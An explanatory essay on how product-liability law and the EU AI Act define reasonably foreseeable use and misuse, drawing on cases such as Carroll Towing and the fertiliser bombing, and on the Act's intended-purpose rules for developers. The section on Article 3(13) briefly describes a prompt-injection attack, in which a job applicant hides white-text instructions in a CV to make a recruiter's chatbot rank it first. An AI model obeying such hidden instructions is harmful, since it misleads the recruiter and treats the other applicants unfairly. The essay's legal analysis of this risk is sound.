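# How AI developers define reasonably foreseeable users and misuse in risk assessments

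## What makes a use or a user reasonably foreseeable

Reasonable foreseeability is a test from accident law and product safety. Courts, regulators and engineers use it to decide which uses of a product its maker has to plan for. These include uses the maker didn't intend, but not everything that could conceivably happen. AI developers apply some version of the test before each release to decide what to test and what to block.

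A company might offer a general-purpose chatbot to anyone with a browser, under terms that forbid automated hiring decisions, set a minimum age of 18 and ban weapons work. A recruiter might still paste in eighty CVs and ask it to rank the applicants. A 15-year-old in distress might start talking to it, and a science graduate who wants to make a weapon might ask it for technical help. The terms show how the company wanted the chatbot to be used, but they don't determine whether it should have expected these users and prepared for them.

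### Possible, probable, foreseen, foreseeable

"Possible", "probable", "foreseen" and "foreseeable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A use is possible if nothing rules it out. For a machine that answers any typed question, nearly every use anyone can describe is possible. A use is probable if it is likely to happen. It is foreseen if somebody at the company expected it, which e-mails and test plans might prove. It is foreseeable if a careful company, knowing what the industry knew at the time, would have expected it, whether or not anyone at this company did.

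A 15-year-old user is reasonably foreseeable even if the developer never considered teenagers, because teenagers try free online services. A user who wants to make a weapon is improbable in any single conversation but quite foreseeable across a hundred million of them. Something a nervous engineer foresees is not reasonably foreseeable if a careful company would be right to dismiss it.

American product law draws similar lines. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999), a federal appeal about a terrorist bombing, the Third Circuit applied a New Jersey rule that excludes events "just possibly foreseeable" and events "simply subjectively foreseen by a particular manufacturer". The rule covers what a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated from the "general experience within the industry when the product was manufactured". Tying the test to the time of manufacture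 guards against hindsight. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* notes that courts accept that nothing looks unforeseeable after an accident, and that one court said in response that the law does not reach "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination".

### What "reasonably" adds

In *Bolton v Stone* (House of Lords, 1951), a ball from a neighbouring cricket ground struck a woman. Balls had left the ground only about six times before, and she lost her case. David (2021), in *Reasonable foreseeability; Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council*, describes this as a finding that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, draws a different lesson from a later cricket-ball case in which the judge considered *Bolton*. Goudie writes that an accident can be reasonably foreseeable and still create no liability, because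 the court must also weigh how serious it would be, how likely it was and what anyone could have done about it.

The difference is partly one of wording. Some lawyers treat the likelihood of harm and the cost of precautions as part of what "reasonably" means, while others use "foreseeable" to mean only that something can be predicted, and weigh those factors afterwards. The cricket club wins under either approach. The difference matters more to a reader of an AI company's risk assessment, because "not reasonably foreseeable" might mean that nobody would attempt a use, or that people will attempt it and the company thinks prevention costs too much.

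The weighing has a famous formula. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge, the *Anna C*, was at fault for having nobody aboard when she broke adrift in New York Harbor, fetched up against a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

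B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1-in-500 chance of breaking loose on a given day, and the damage would come to $50,000. P × L is then $100 a day. An owner who does without an attendant is negligent if the attendant would have cost $30 a day, but not if the cost would have been $300. Strictly, only the harm an attendant would prevent should count, so one who could save the barge half the time is worth $50 a day.

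Rarity alone does not excuse anyone under this test. If the accident were a hundred times rarer and the damage a thousand times greater, P × L would rise from $100 to $1,000. Lord Reid took a similar view in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, a 1966 appeal to the Privy Council about a fire in Sydney Harbour. He wrote that if a risk is "a real risk and not a mere possibility", a reasonable man neglects it, even when it is small, only for a valid reason such as considerable expense.

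Hand put no figures on the *Anna C* case and did not claim that anyone could. He thought no general rule was available, since the danger changes with the weather and the crowding of the harbour, and he accepted that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He based his decision on the season and the war, because in short January days, with barges constantly on the move, the owner should have expected somebody else to handle the lines carelessly. Product engineers have their own term for planning around this kind of ordinary carelessness.

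### The phrase in product safety

Early American product liability law covered only the uses a manufacturer intended. According to In Compliance Magazine, the California Supreme Court's founding decision in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* confined liability to cases where a product was "unsafe for its intended use". By 1998 the American Law Institute had accepted, in the comments to its restatement of the law, that a manufacturer may also be liable for foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification.

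Engineers' standard definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse comes from Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which the two international standards organisations wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines it as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note adds that every kind of user counts, including children, older people and disabled people. The 1999 wording, preserved in Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, is nearly identical but has "may result" instead of "can result". The EU's AI Act uses a similar definition that also covers interaction with other systems.

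The definition sets no probability threshold and does not mention cost. ISO/IEC leave both for later steps in the procedure. The assessor first identifies the likely users, "including vulnerable consumers and others affected by the product", then the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards. After that, the assessor estimates the risk as a combination of probability and severity, and reduces it until it is tolerable by the current values of society. Under this procedure, a company cannot drop a misuse from the list merely because it is uncommon. The recruiter's job applicants also belong in the analysis as "others affected", even though they never use the chatbot.

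Guide 51's definition of harm fits AI less well, because it covers only injury or damage to health, property or the environment. An applicant whom the chatbot ranks unfairly has not obviously suffered any of these. Guide 50, a companion guide on child safety also titled *Safety aspects* (2014), covers products that children are likely to encounter, even if the products weren't made for them. But it leaves out psychological harm and defines a child as someone under 14, both of which exclude a 15-year-old in distress.

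### The oven door

In July 1964, four-year-old Brenda Ritter opened the drop-down door of an oven and put her foot on it to look into a pot on top. The range toppled onto her and her sister, and boiling water scalded them both. American Motors, the manufacturer, argued that it could not be liable because standing on an oven door is an abnormal use.

In *Ritter v. Narragansett Electric Company* (1971), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island kept American Motors in the case because a jury could find that the danger of using a range's door "as a shelf" was foreseeable. The judges pointed to the company's long experience with such ranges, to a door on which users could rest heavy objects, and to evidence that the range tipped forward under about 30 pounds. The company had warned nobody.

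Using an oven door as a shelf is different from standing on it, but the court did not require American Motors to have foreseen a hungry girl climbing up to look into a saucepan. It was enough that people would put weight on the door, and a small child weighs about as much as it took to tip the stove. A misuse is easier to foresee when it is described more generally, and many arguments about AI misuse depend on how general the description is. For example, it is easy to predict that some unhappy teenager will confide in a chatbot, but not to predict the particular conversation that ends badly.

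*Ritter* was not a clear win for the family either. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that a finding of abnormal use would relieve the manufacturer of liability. The same facts could support a finding that the use was foreseeable or that it was abnormal. Courts often reach different answers on similar facts. In Compliance Magazine, drawing on David Owen's treatise on product liability, cites cases in which young people rocked a drinks machine until it fell and killed them, which some courts have called foreseeable and others unforeseeable.

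### The fertiliser bomb

On February 26, 1993, terrorists set off a bomb under the World Trade Center and killed six people. They had made it from ammonium nitrate, urea and nitric acid. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued the fertiliser manufacturers, and its complaint looks strong under Hand's formula. A method patented in 1968 made ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable by mixing in five to ten per cent of another fertiliser, at nominal extra cost, and it had been royalty-free since 1985. Bombers had used ammonium nitrate at the University of Wisconsin decades earlier. Several European governments had restricted such fertilisers, and Peru had banned their sale in 1992.

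The Third Circuit assumed all of this was true and still rejected the case. The judges reasoned that the fertiliser was harmless until somebody altered it, and that a manufacturer has no duty to prevent a criminal misuse "entirely foreign to the purpose for which the product was intended". They also held that the bombing was not objectively foreseeable, because one accidental explosion fifty years before, one domestic attack almost thirty years before and scattered incidents abroad made it only a remote possibility. Any knowledge the manufacturers had of earlier bombings showed only what they subjectively foresaw. Under New York law, the Port Authority would have lost even if the bombing had been foreseeable. The judges cited a case in which somebody had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules; the maker had no duty to design against tampering, even though the same thing had happened four years earlier.

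The court's treatment of the earlier bombings is the hardest part to accept, because an industry's "general experience" consists largely of incidents like these, and governments had thought them serious enough to legislate. Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result but wrote separately that its value as precedent rested on "a slender and temporal reed", the lack of foreseeability, and that experience and the failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties. Each attack makes the next one easier to foresee, and In Compliance Magazine similarly warns manufacturers that misuse that was unforeseeable on the day of sale can become foreseeable as reports come in.

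### Why malice got different treatment

Courts have usually held manufacturers liable when a child steps on an oven door and tips the range over, but not when a bomber uses their product, although neither use was intended. The likelihood of the event is only part of the reason. Courts also tend to treat the bomber's choice to do harm as the real cause. In addition, bombers work around obstacles. The Third Circuit doubted that any warning to fertiliser dealers would have stopped such determined people, whereas a range that stays upright protects every child who steps on its door.

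*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, restricts reasonably foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable human behavior" in good faith. It classes knowingly unlawful use as abuse, which manufacturers need not consider except in some areas such as security. Deliberate misuse can still be reasonably foreseeable under this definition if it is lawful. For example, a recruiter who has read a ban on using an AI system to rank applicants, but does it anyway to save time, is a foreseeable misuser as long as no employment law forbids it. Not every definition has this limit. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), simply notes that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional".

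Courts have also made exceptions, notably where a product is partly meant to keep criminals out. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, victims and their families sued Boeing over cockpit doors that hijackers had got through. A federal trial judge in New York refused to dismiss most of these claims (S.D.N.Y.'s *In Re September 11 Litigation*, 2003). Nobody had combined a hijacking with a suicide attack before, but hijackings were familiar, and the judge wrote that a crash after intruders took over the cockpit was "the very risk that Boeing should reasonably have foreseen". The judge distinguished the fertiliser case on that basis. FindLaw likens the reasoning to a landlord's duty to fit a secure lock on the front door. That duty exists because of burglars, so a burglar's arrival cannot end it. The ruling was preliminary, based on allegations that the plaintiffs had not yet had to prove.

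A chatbot that helps the graduate is like the fertiliser in that it has many innocent uses. But a company that has built a filter against weapons questions has plainly thought about the person it wants to keep out, which may make its chatbot more like the cockpit door. Judges have begun to face questions of this kind in lawsuits over chatbots.

### A product with no single purpose

All these cases involve products with one main job. An oven cooks and fertiliser feeds crops, so a court can judge a misuse by how far it departs from that job. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) describes general-purpose AI as a platform for many end uses, which people can apply in many sectors at once and which may have abilities that nobody expected. If the purpose of a chatbot is to help with whatever people type, ranking CVs hardly counts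 as misuse. Unexpected abilities also make the test harder to apply, because a developer cannot easily consult the general experience of the industry about something that no earlier model could do.

Rare uses also become more foreseeable as the number of users grows. If one user in a million asks in earnest for help with a weapon, a chatbot with a hundred million users has a hundred such people. The company cannot call them a remote possibility, even though it may never be able to identify them.

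On the other hand, the AI company's control over its product makes its position harder to defend than the fertiliser maker's. The Third Circuit stressed that the manufacturers had no control over their product after the sale. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and change the model after release. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download, its position is much closer to the fertiliser maker's.

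### Who decides, and where they write it down

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses it under its own authority. When the recruiter works through a company account, the employer is the deployer and knows things the developer does not, such as what the job is and whether a person will check the ranking. The 15-year-old uses the developer's product directly, with no deployer in between.

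Developers record their assumptions about users in several documents. The usage policy lists what users may not do, and would contain the ban on ranking applicants. A model card or system card, published with a model or product, describes its uses, limits and test results, so readers can check whether anyone tested conversations with a distressed teenager. The safety framework covers the most severe risks. It is based on threat models, which describe how something the model can do could lead to harm, including who would act and how. The science graduate should appear in one of these threat models.

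*In Compliance Magazine* warns manufacturers that a plaintiff may treat a hazard listed in a risk assessment as an admission that the hazard was foreseeable, and suggests some screening before hazards are listed. It also warns that a plaintiff can use an omission to argue that the company looked only at the uses it intended. In doubtful cases, it advises companies to include the misuse and record why they think it unlikely.

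## Intended purpose: how developers say what a model is for

Misuse means use outside a product's intended purpose, so someone has to state that purpose before anyone can say what counts as misuse. With AI models, the developer usually does this. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a chatbot is using it as intended if the company behind it describes it as an assistant for any task, but misusing it if the company describes it as a tool for drafting letters.

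Developers have reasons to describe a model's purpose both broadly, to attract customers, and narrowly, to exclude problematic uses. A company can try to do both by advertising the model broadly and listing the exclusions in its terms. Much of the current argument in Europe is about whether this approach works.

### From model cards to usage policies

The model card that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 had a section on intended use, where developers would list a model's main uses, its main users, and the uses that were out of scope. For a model that flags abusive comments, a developer might list sorting comments for human review as the main use, forum moderators as the main users, and automatic bans as out of scope.

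Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sees a close match between these model cards and the documentation that the AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. Teichmann uses the term "integrator" for a company that builds a product on another company's model. The integrator might use the model card to assess the risks of its own product, and then write documents for its customers. It also decides what the finished system is for. For example, a software firm that builds a general model into an HR screening tool has chosen recruitment. A public chatbot has no integrator. A recruiter who uses one is using the developer's own product, so the only account of its purpose is the developer's.

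General-purpose models don't fit Mitchell's three entries well. Anthropic's March 2024 card for Claude 3 still had headings for intended and unintended uses. The company listed conversation, coding and work with text as intended uses. Under unintended uses, it warned against relying on the model alone where a wrong answer could do harm, and said Claude could support a lawyer or a doctor but should not replace one. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 listed kinds of task that suited the model and referred readers to a separate policy for prohibited uses. Lists like these describe what a model is good at and hardly mention who will use it. Work with text, for example, can include ranking job applicants' CVs, and conversation can include talking with a 15-year-old in distress.

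Developers mostly state exclusions in their usage policies and terms. In the versions in force at the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibited help with making weapons, but their rules on age and hiring differed. Anthropic required users of its chatbot to be at least 18, whereas OpenAI and Google allowed users from age 13. None of the three banned AI in hiring outright. Anthropic classed CV screening as a high-risk use and asked for review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was used. OpenAI and Google prohibited automated employment decisions without human supervision.

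All three policies therefore excluded the graduate who wants a weapon. Anthropic's also excluded the 15-year-old, who could be a legitimate user of the other two companies' chatbots. The recruiter could comply with all three by reading the ranking before phoning anyone. Human review is a sensible safeguard, but a developer that allows ranking if a person reviews it has not excluded ranking, which matters a good deal under EU law.

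### The EU definition and the draft guidelines

The AI Act imposes its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. That list is exhaustive and covers eight areas, including employment.

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents, sales materials and public statements all help to establish what that use is.

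The definition became more contentious on 19 May 2026, when the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission takes "intended to be used" in Annex III to mean the same as "intended purpose", so a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose includes a listed use. Providers make this assessment themselves before release, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, whether or not anyone has yet used the system for a listed use.

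Under paragraph 12, the Commission would count high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable in documents that "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". This applies particularly where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. The relevant documents include instructions, advertising, contracts, terms of service and usage policies. A provider cannot avoid this result by "merely asserting" in its terms that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples or product positioning promote them. It has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

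DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut, because many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment and other work that Annex III covers.

The Commission also distinguishes purpose from foreseeable misuse, since misuse is by definition use outside the purpose. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, concludes that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the purpose. Yet under paragraph 12, reasonable foreseeability helps determine how far the purpose extends. These positions are compatible only if one reads the provider's documents first. If the documents coherently exclude ranking applicants, a foreseeable ranking is misuse; otherwise, its foreseeability is a reason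 to count it as part of the purpose.

A system is not high-risk merely because it is capable of a high-risk use. In a footnote, the European Commission says that tools for comparing tenders do not become high-risk "just because they are theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed bidder, but would if they in effect selected the person instead of the proposal. The developer of such a tool benefits from having stated a narrow purpose, which the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has not done.

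The draft guidelines are not binding, and the final version will not be law either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, market surveillance authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that the consultation closed in July with business groups worried about general-purpose AI. The text was still a draft on 7 September, when the software trade body BSA (2026) published its comments. A compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for the final version. The Annex III duties apply only from 2 December 2027 because an amending regulation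 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

### The recruiter under three sets of documents

Annex III covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads "evaluate" broadly, to include scoring, ranking and qualitative judgements of a candidate's suitability. A system is covered if it appreciably influences who gets the job, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others, even if it doesn't make the final decision. This applies even when a recruiter can override the ranking, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

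The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, exempts tools that organise information from CVs into a searchable database or schedule interviews, because these are narrow procedural tasks. A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs to a vacancy is outside the high-risk category altogether, because the candidate controls it and the employer plays no part. The draft also exempts a system that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter, but a system that works out the qualifications itself and then recommends candidates based on their CVs is high-risk.

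A public chatbot can do all of these things with the same CV, so its status depends heavily on which of them the company says it is for. Three versions of the company's documents show this.

In the first version, the company advertises an assistant for everything people do at work, and its terms do not mention hiring. Recruiters can paste in CVs, and many will. Ranking applicants is then part of the intended purpose, and the chatbot is high-risk. Before putting it on the market, the company must set up risk management, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and instructions for employers, and register the system in an EU database. The recruiter's employer is an ordinary deployer using the product as intended.

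In the second case, the company adds a clause to its terms that forbids any use in recruitment. Its website still has a page for HR teams, on which a customer describes narrowing eighty applications to five. The clause has no effect under paragraph 12 because the company is promoting the use it forbids, so the chatbot is still high-risk.

In the third, the company states in its terms, usage policy, instructions and technical documents that customers may not use the chatbot to rank, score or shortlist job applicants. It takes down the HR page, and its sales staff stop demonstrating the feature. Ranking is now outside the intended purpose, so the chatbot is not high-risk on this ground. A recruiter who uses it to rank applicants anyway is misusing it.

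Under Article 25, anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. An employer might therefore take on those duties if a recruiter uses a chatbot for a forbidden task. This depends largely on whether merely using the chatbot that way counts as modifying its intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when Article 25 applies.

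A company that forbids "automated hiring decisions" in its terms but never mentions hiring elsewhere is harder to classify. Its marketing does not contradict the ban, but the Commission wants limits stated in all the materials, and this one appears only in the terms. The ban's wording is a bigger problem. A recruiter who studies a model's ranking of applicants and then chooses whom to interview has arguably not automated the decision, and so has not broken the ban, although the Commission regards this kind of ranking as high-risk.

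The usage policies of late 2025 had the same weakness. A developer that allows AI in hiring if a person reviews the result seems to have included a high-risk use in the intended purpose, with a condition attached. Some critics want the Commission to be firmer about such conditions. According to CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the civil-society group CDT Europe thinks several of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. It points to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when the decision is formally theirs.

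The analysis changes again if the employer connects the chatbot to its recruitment software, so that one program extracts the CVs, the chatbot compares them and another sends the invitations. Where several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as a single system. It wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk task into harmless-looking parts. BSA objects that a low-risk component should not become high-risk just because someone downstream builds it into something else.

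### Whether a ban narrows responsibility

BSA argues more broadly that the Act makes classification depend on the intended purpose, and that the Commission should respect this. It wants the sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses removed from paragraph 12. On this view, a developer that has excluded recruitment has said what its product is for, and other companies are responsible for what they do with it.

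The Act gives this argument some support. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions. Under Article 25, a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one need not hand over documentation to a company that does so. Teichmann's principles for dividing duties also partly support the argument. One of them is control, and the employer controls which applicants it enters into the chatbot and whether anyone checks the output. It seems odd to hold a provider responsible when an employer ignores its clear ban.

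DLA Piper goes further and argues that the user of a multi-purpose system, not its provider, defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use the provider intends. The firm accepts that paragraph 12 may complicate matters for providers.

One objection to relying on a developer's bans is that they are easy to write and can go unenforced. A company may forbid recruitment, know that recruiters are ignoring the ban, and keep collecting their subscriptions. Another of Teichmann's principles, foreseeability, assigns duties to whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent a harm. A developer can predict that some recruiters will rank applicants without knowing of a particular employer. Product law has long been wary of letting manufacturers decide for themselves which uses they are responsible for. The manufacturer of Brenda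 Ritter's oven never intended its door to be used as a step, but that did not settle whether it was liable. How much terms of use protect a developer in court is a separate question from how regulators classify its system.

Developers reply that they cannot police every use of a general-purpose product. BSA complains that the Commission would treat such systems as high-risk "if any potential downstream high-risk usage is not prevented". In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, the blogger abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, thinks such arguments misrepresent paragraph 12. On this reading, the paragraph applies to systems that providers present as able to do anything and don't genuinely limit. A provider can comply with the high-risk rules or build a version that blocks high-risk uses,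 but it cannot sell an unrestricted product and skip the obligations. As evidence that such blocking is possible, abeldantas points out that the companies already train their chatbots to refuse requests for weapons instructions.

Recruiters' requests are harder to filter than requests about weapons, because very few people have a good reason to ask for a bomb recipe, while careful job applicants often compare their CV with the job description. A filter strict enough to stop every recruiter would also block many job-seekers, whose use the Commission places outside the high-risk category. A developer could still catch the obvious cases, such as a request to rank eighty CVs, which does not look like one person's job hunt. It cannot do even that once it has published the model's weights and people are running the model on their own computers. Teichmann notes that the Act relaxes some duties for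 openly released models for this reason.

Paragraph 12 asks for documents that limit the system's use consistently. It does not require the provider to prevent the use or build a technical barrier, so it is less demanding than BSA and abeldantas make it sound. A developer could comply by rewriting its documents and giving up its sales to HR departments, which would cost it money but would not pose a hard engineering problem. This weakens the industry's reply. It also exposes a gap in the Commission's draft, because recruiters could go on ranking applicants with the same model, and the applicants would be no better protected unless their prospective employer took on the duties that the developer had avoided.

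The wording of the purpose matters less for the other two users, because none of the eight areas of Annex III, which include education, policing, migration and the courts, covers a 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot or a graduate who wants to make a weapon. A weapons ban makes the graduate a misuser. The 15-year-old is a misuser only if the developer has set a higher age limit, such as Anthropic's 18. The rules for misuse determine what a developer has to do about misusers.

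## Reasonably foreseeable misuse as regulations define it

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not for other misuse. The definition in Article 3 closely follows the one product engineers use and works best for a system with a clear purpose. For the largest general-purpose models, the Act uses a different test that does not depend on a purpose. California and New York have chosen a third approach, based on the number of casualties and the cost of the damage.

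### Article 3(13), clause by clause

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but can arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

Regulations define misuse by how someone uses a system. If a chatbot invents a candidate's qualification while a recruiter is following the instructions, the chatbot has malfunctioned, but nobody has misused it.

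To count as misuse, a use must conflict with the system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider has specified. People can therefore misuse a system while using it for its intended task. For example, suppose the instructions for a CV-ranking tool tell recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone. A recruiter who rejects the sixty lowest-ranked applicants without reading their applications is misusing the tool, even though it is designed to rank applicants.

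The Act's definition covers misuse that "may result", so it sets no minimum probability. Likelihood matters later, as in the engineers' Guide 51, because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" is circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. Engineers use "readily predictable human behaviour", which the legislators put in an explanatory recital rather than in the definition. Under *Recital 65*, as published by the European Commission, providers should cover uses that they can reasonably expect to result from such behaviour, given the particular system's characteristics. "Readily predictable" sounds narrower than "reasonably foreseeable". It is easy to predict that busy recruiters will skip the reading, but it might take careful analysis to foresee that some will use the same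 tool to choose whom to make redundant. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a provider that planned only for the obvious misuses may not comply.

The definition doesn't limit whose behaviour counts. A job applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV so that a recruiter's chatbot ranks it first. The applicant never uses the chatbot, but the recruiter uses it on input that the applicant predictably doctored, which arguably fits the definition. The definition also doesn't require good faith or lawful conduct, whereas the one from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, does. Under its wording, a graduate who wants to make a weapon can therefore be a foreseeable misuser too.

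Guide 51 has no equivalent of the last clause, on interaction with other systems. Under that clause, misuse can occur without anyone choosing it. For example, an employer might install an AI agent to clear a manager's inbox. The agent finds eighty job applications, passes them to a chatbot whose terms forbid ranking applicants, and asks for the best five. The other system can also be ordinary software. A spreadsheet that deletes every applicant scoring below 70 turns a score that the provider meant as advice into an automatic rejection.

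It is unclear whether "reasonably foreseeable" in Article 3(13) also limits the clause on interaction with other systems. If those words apply only to human behaviour, a provider would have to plan for any interaction, however strange. That reading is implausible, because the term being defined is itself *reasonably foreseeable* misuse. Even if only reasonably foreseeable interactions count, the clause is demanding, since providers have long experience with careless people but much less basis for predicting how other companies' software will interact with theirs.

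### Article 9, step by step

The definition has practical effect mainly through Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists four steps for doing this. If a company advertises its chatbot for all office work, including hiring, and tells customers that a person should review every ranking of applicants, the chatbot is high-risk and the company must complete all four steps.

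Article 9(2)(a) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For example, the provider of a chatbot that screens job applicants might find that the chatbot marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, which would disadvantage mothers.

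Under point (b), it estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse includes the recruiter skipping the review and the manager using the rankings to plan redundancies.

Point (c) deals with misuses that nobody predicted. The provider has to evaluate other risks that appear in its post-market monitoring data, which it collects from actual use. For example, a year after release, the provider might learn that recruiters are pasting in applicants' social media posts and asking which applicants seem difficult to manage. Because Article 9 describes a continuous process with regular reviews, this practice goes into the next assessment as a known risk, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it.

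Point (d) requires the provider to adopt measures to address the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. Read literally, this would require the company to evaluate the risk from recruiters who skip the review, but not to address it. But paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include those from misuse. Recital 65 also refers to mitigation measures for foreseeable misuse. The better reading is that the measures must cover misuse, though legislators did not fix the cross-reference in the 2026 amendments.

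Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or "adequate technical information". Even an entirely predictable misuse can therefore fall outside Article 9 if the provider can do nothing sensible about it. Some English lawyers similarly read the cost of precautions into the word "reasonably". In practice, paragraph 3 probably excludes few misuses, because a provider can nearly always supply a warning, and under Recital 65 the instructions should describe foreseeable misuses that may create risks.

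A provider may also have to supply little more than a warning. Under Recital 65, providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although they are encouraged to consider it. This is a significant concession for chatbots, because developers teach models to refuse requests largely through further training. Without it, they still have filters, interface design and written instructions. The paragraphs on testing require providers to test that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against metrics and thresholds appropriate to that purpose, and do not mention misuse. A separate paragraph on under-18s and other vulnerable groups also refers to the intended purpose.

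The risk that remains after all the measures must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgment, so initially the provider does. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann interprets the standard using the safety engineering rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this view, the provider must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and should not release a system whose risk stays unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, under which the barge owner could skip any precaution that cost slightly more than the harm it would prevent.

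Neither approach gives the company a numeric limit for unfair rankings. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias and leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to settle them over time. Two providers could find the same bias against people with career breaks and disagree on whether it is acceptable.

### The misusers Article 9 misses

The larger limitation is that Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. These include recruitment tools, but mostly not other tools that are misused for recruitment. For example, a recruiter might rank applicants with a chatbot whose documents consistently rule out that use. This is a clear case of foreseeable misuse, but Article 9 doesn't require the chatbot's provider to evaluate the risk unless the chatbot is high-risk for some other reason.

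If the company markets the chatbot for hiring, the whole chatbot is a high-risk system, and point (b) covers risks to health and safety from any foreseeable misuse of it. The company would then have to evaluate requests for help with weapons under Article 9, while a competitor with the same model but no HR customers would not. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted this duty to depend on who buys the product, and they dealt with weapons risks mainly through the separate rules for the largest models.

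### When the duties apply

Article 9 does not bind anyone yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules. According to its preamble, technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late, which had made the rules more burdensome than expected. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

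The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). National market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026, more than a year before the first of these duties applies.

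### A ban that depends on foreseeability

The same amendments added a rule under which foreseeable misuse can make a product illegal. The Act now prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

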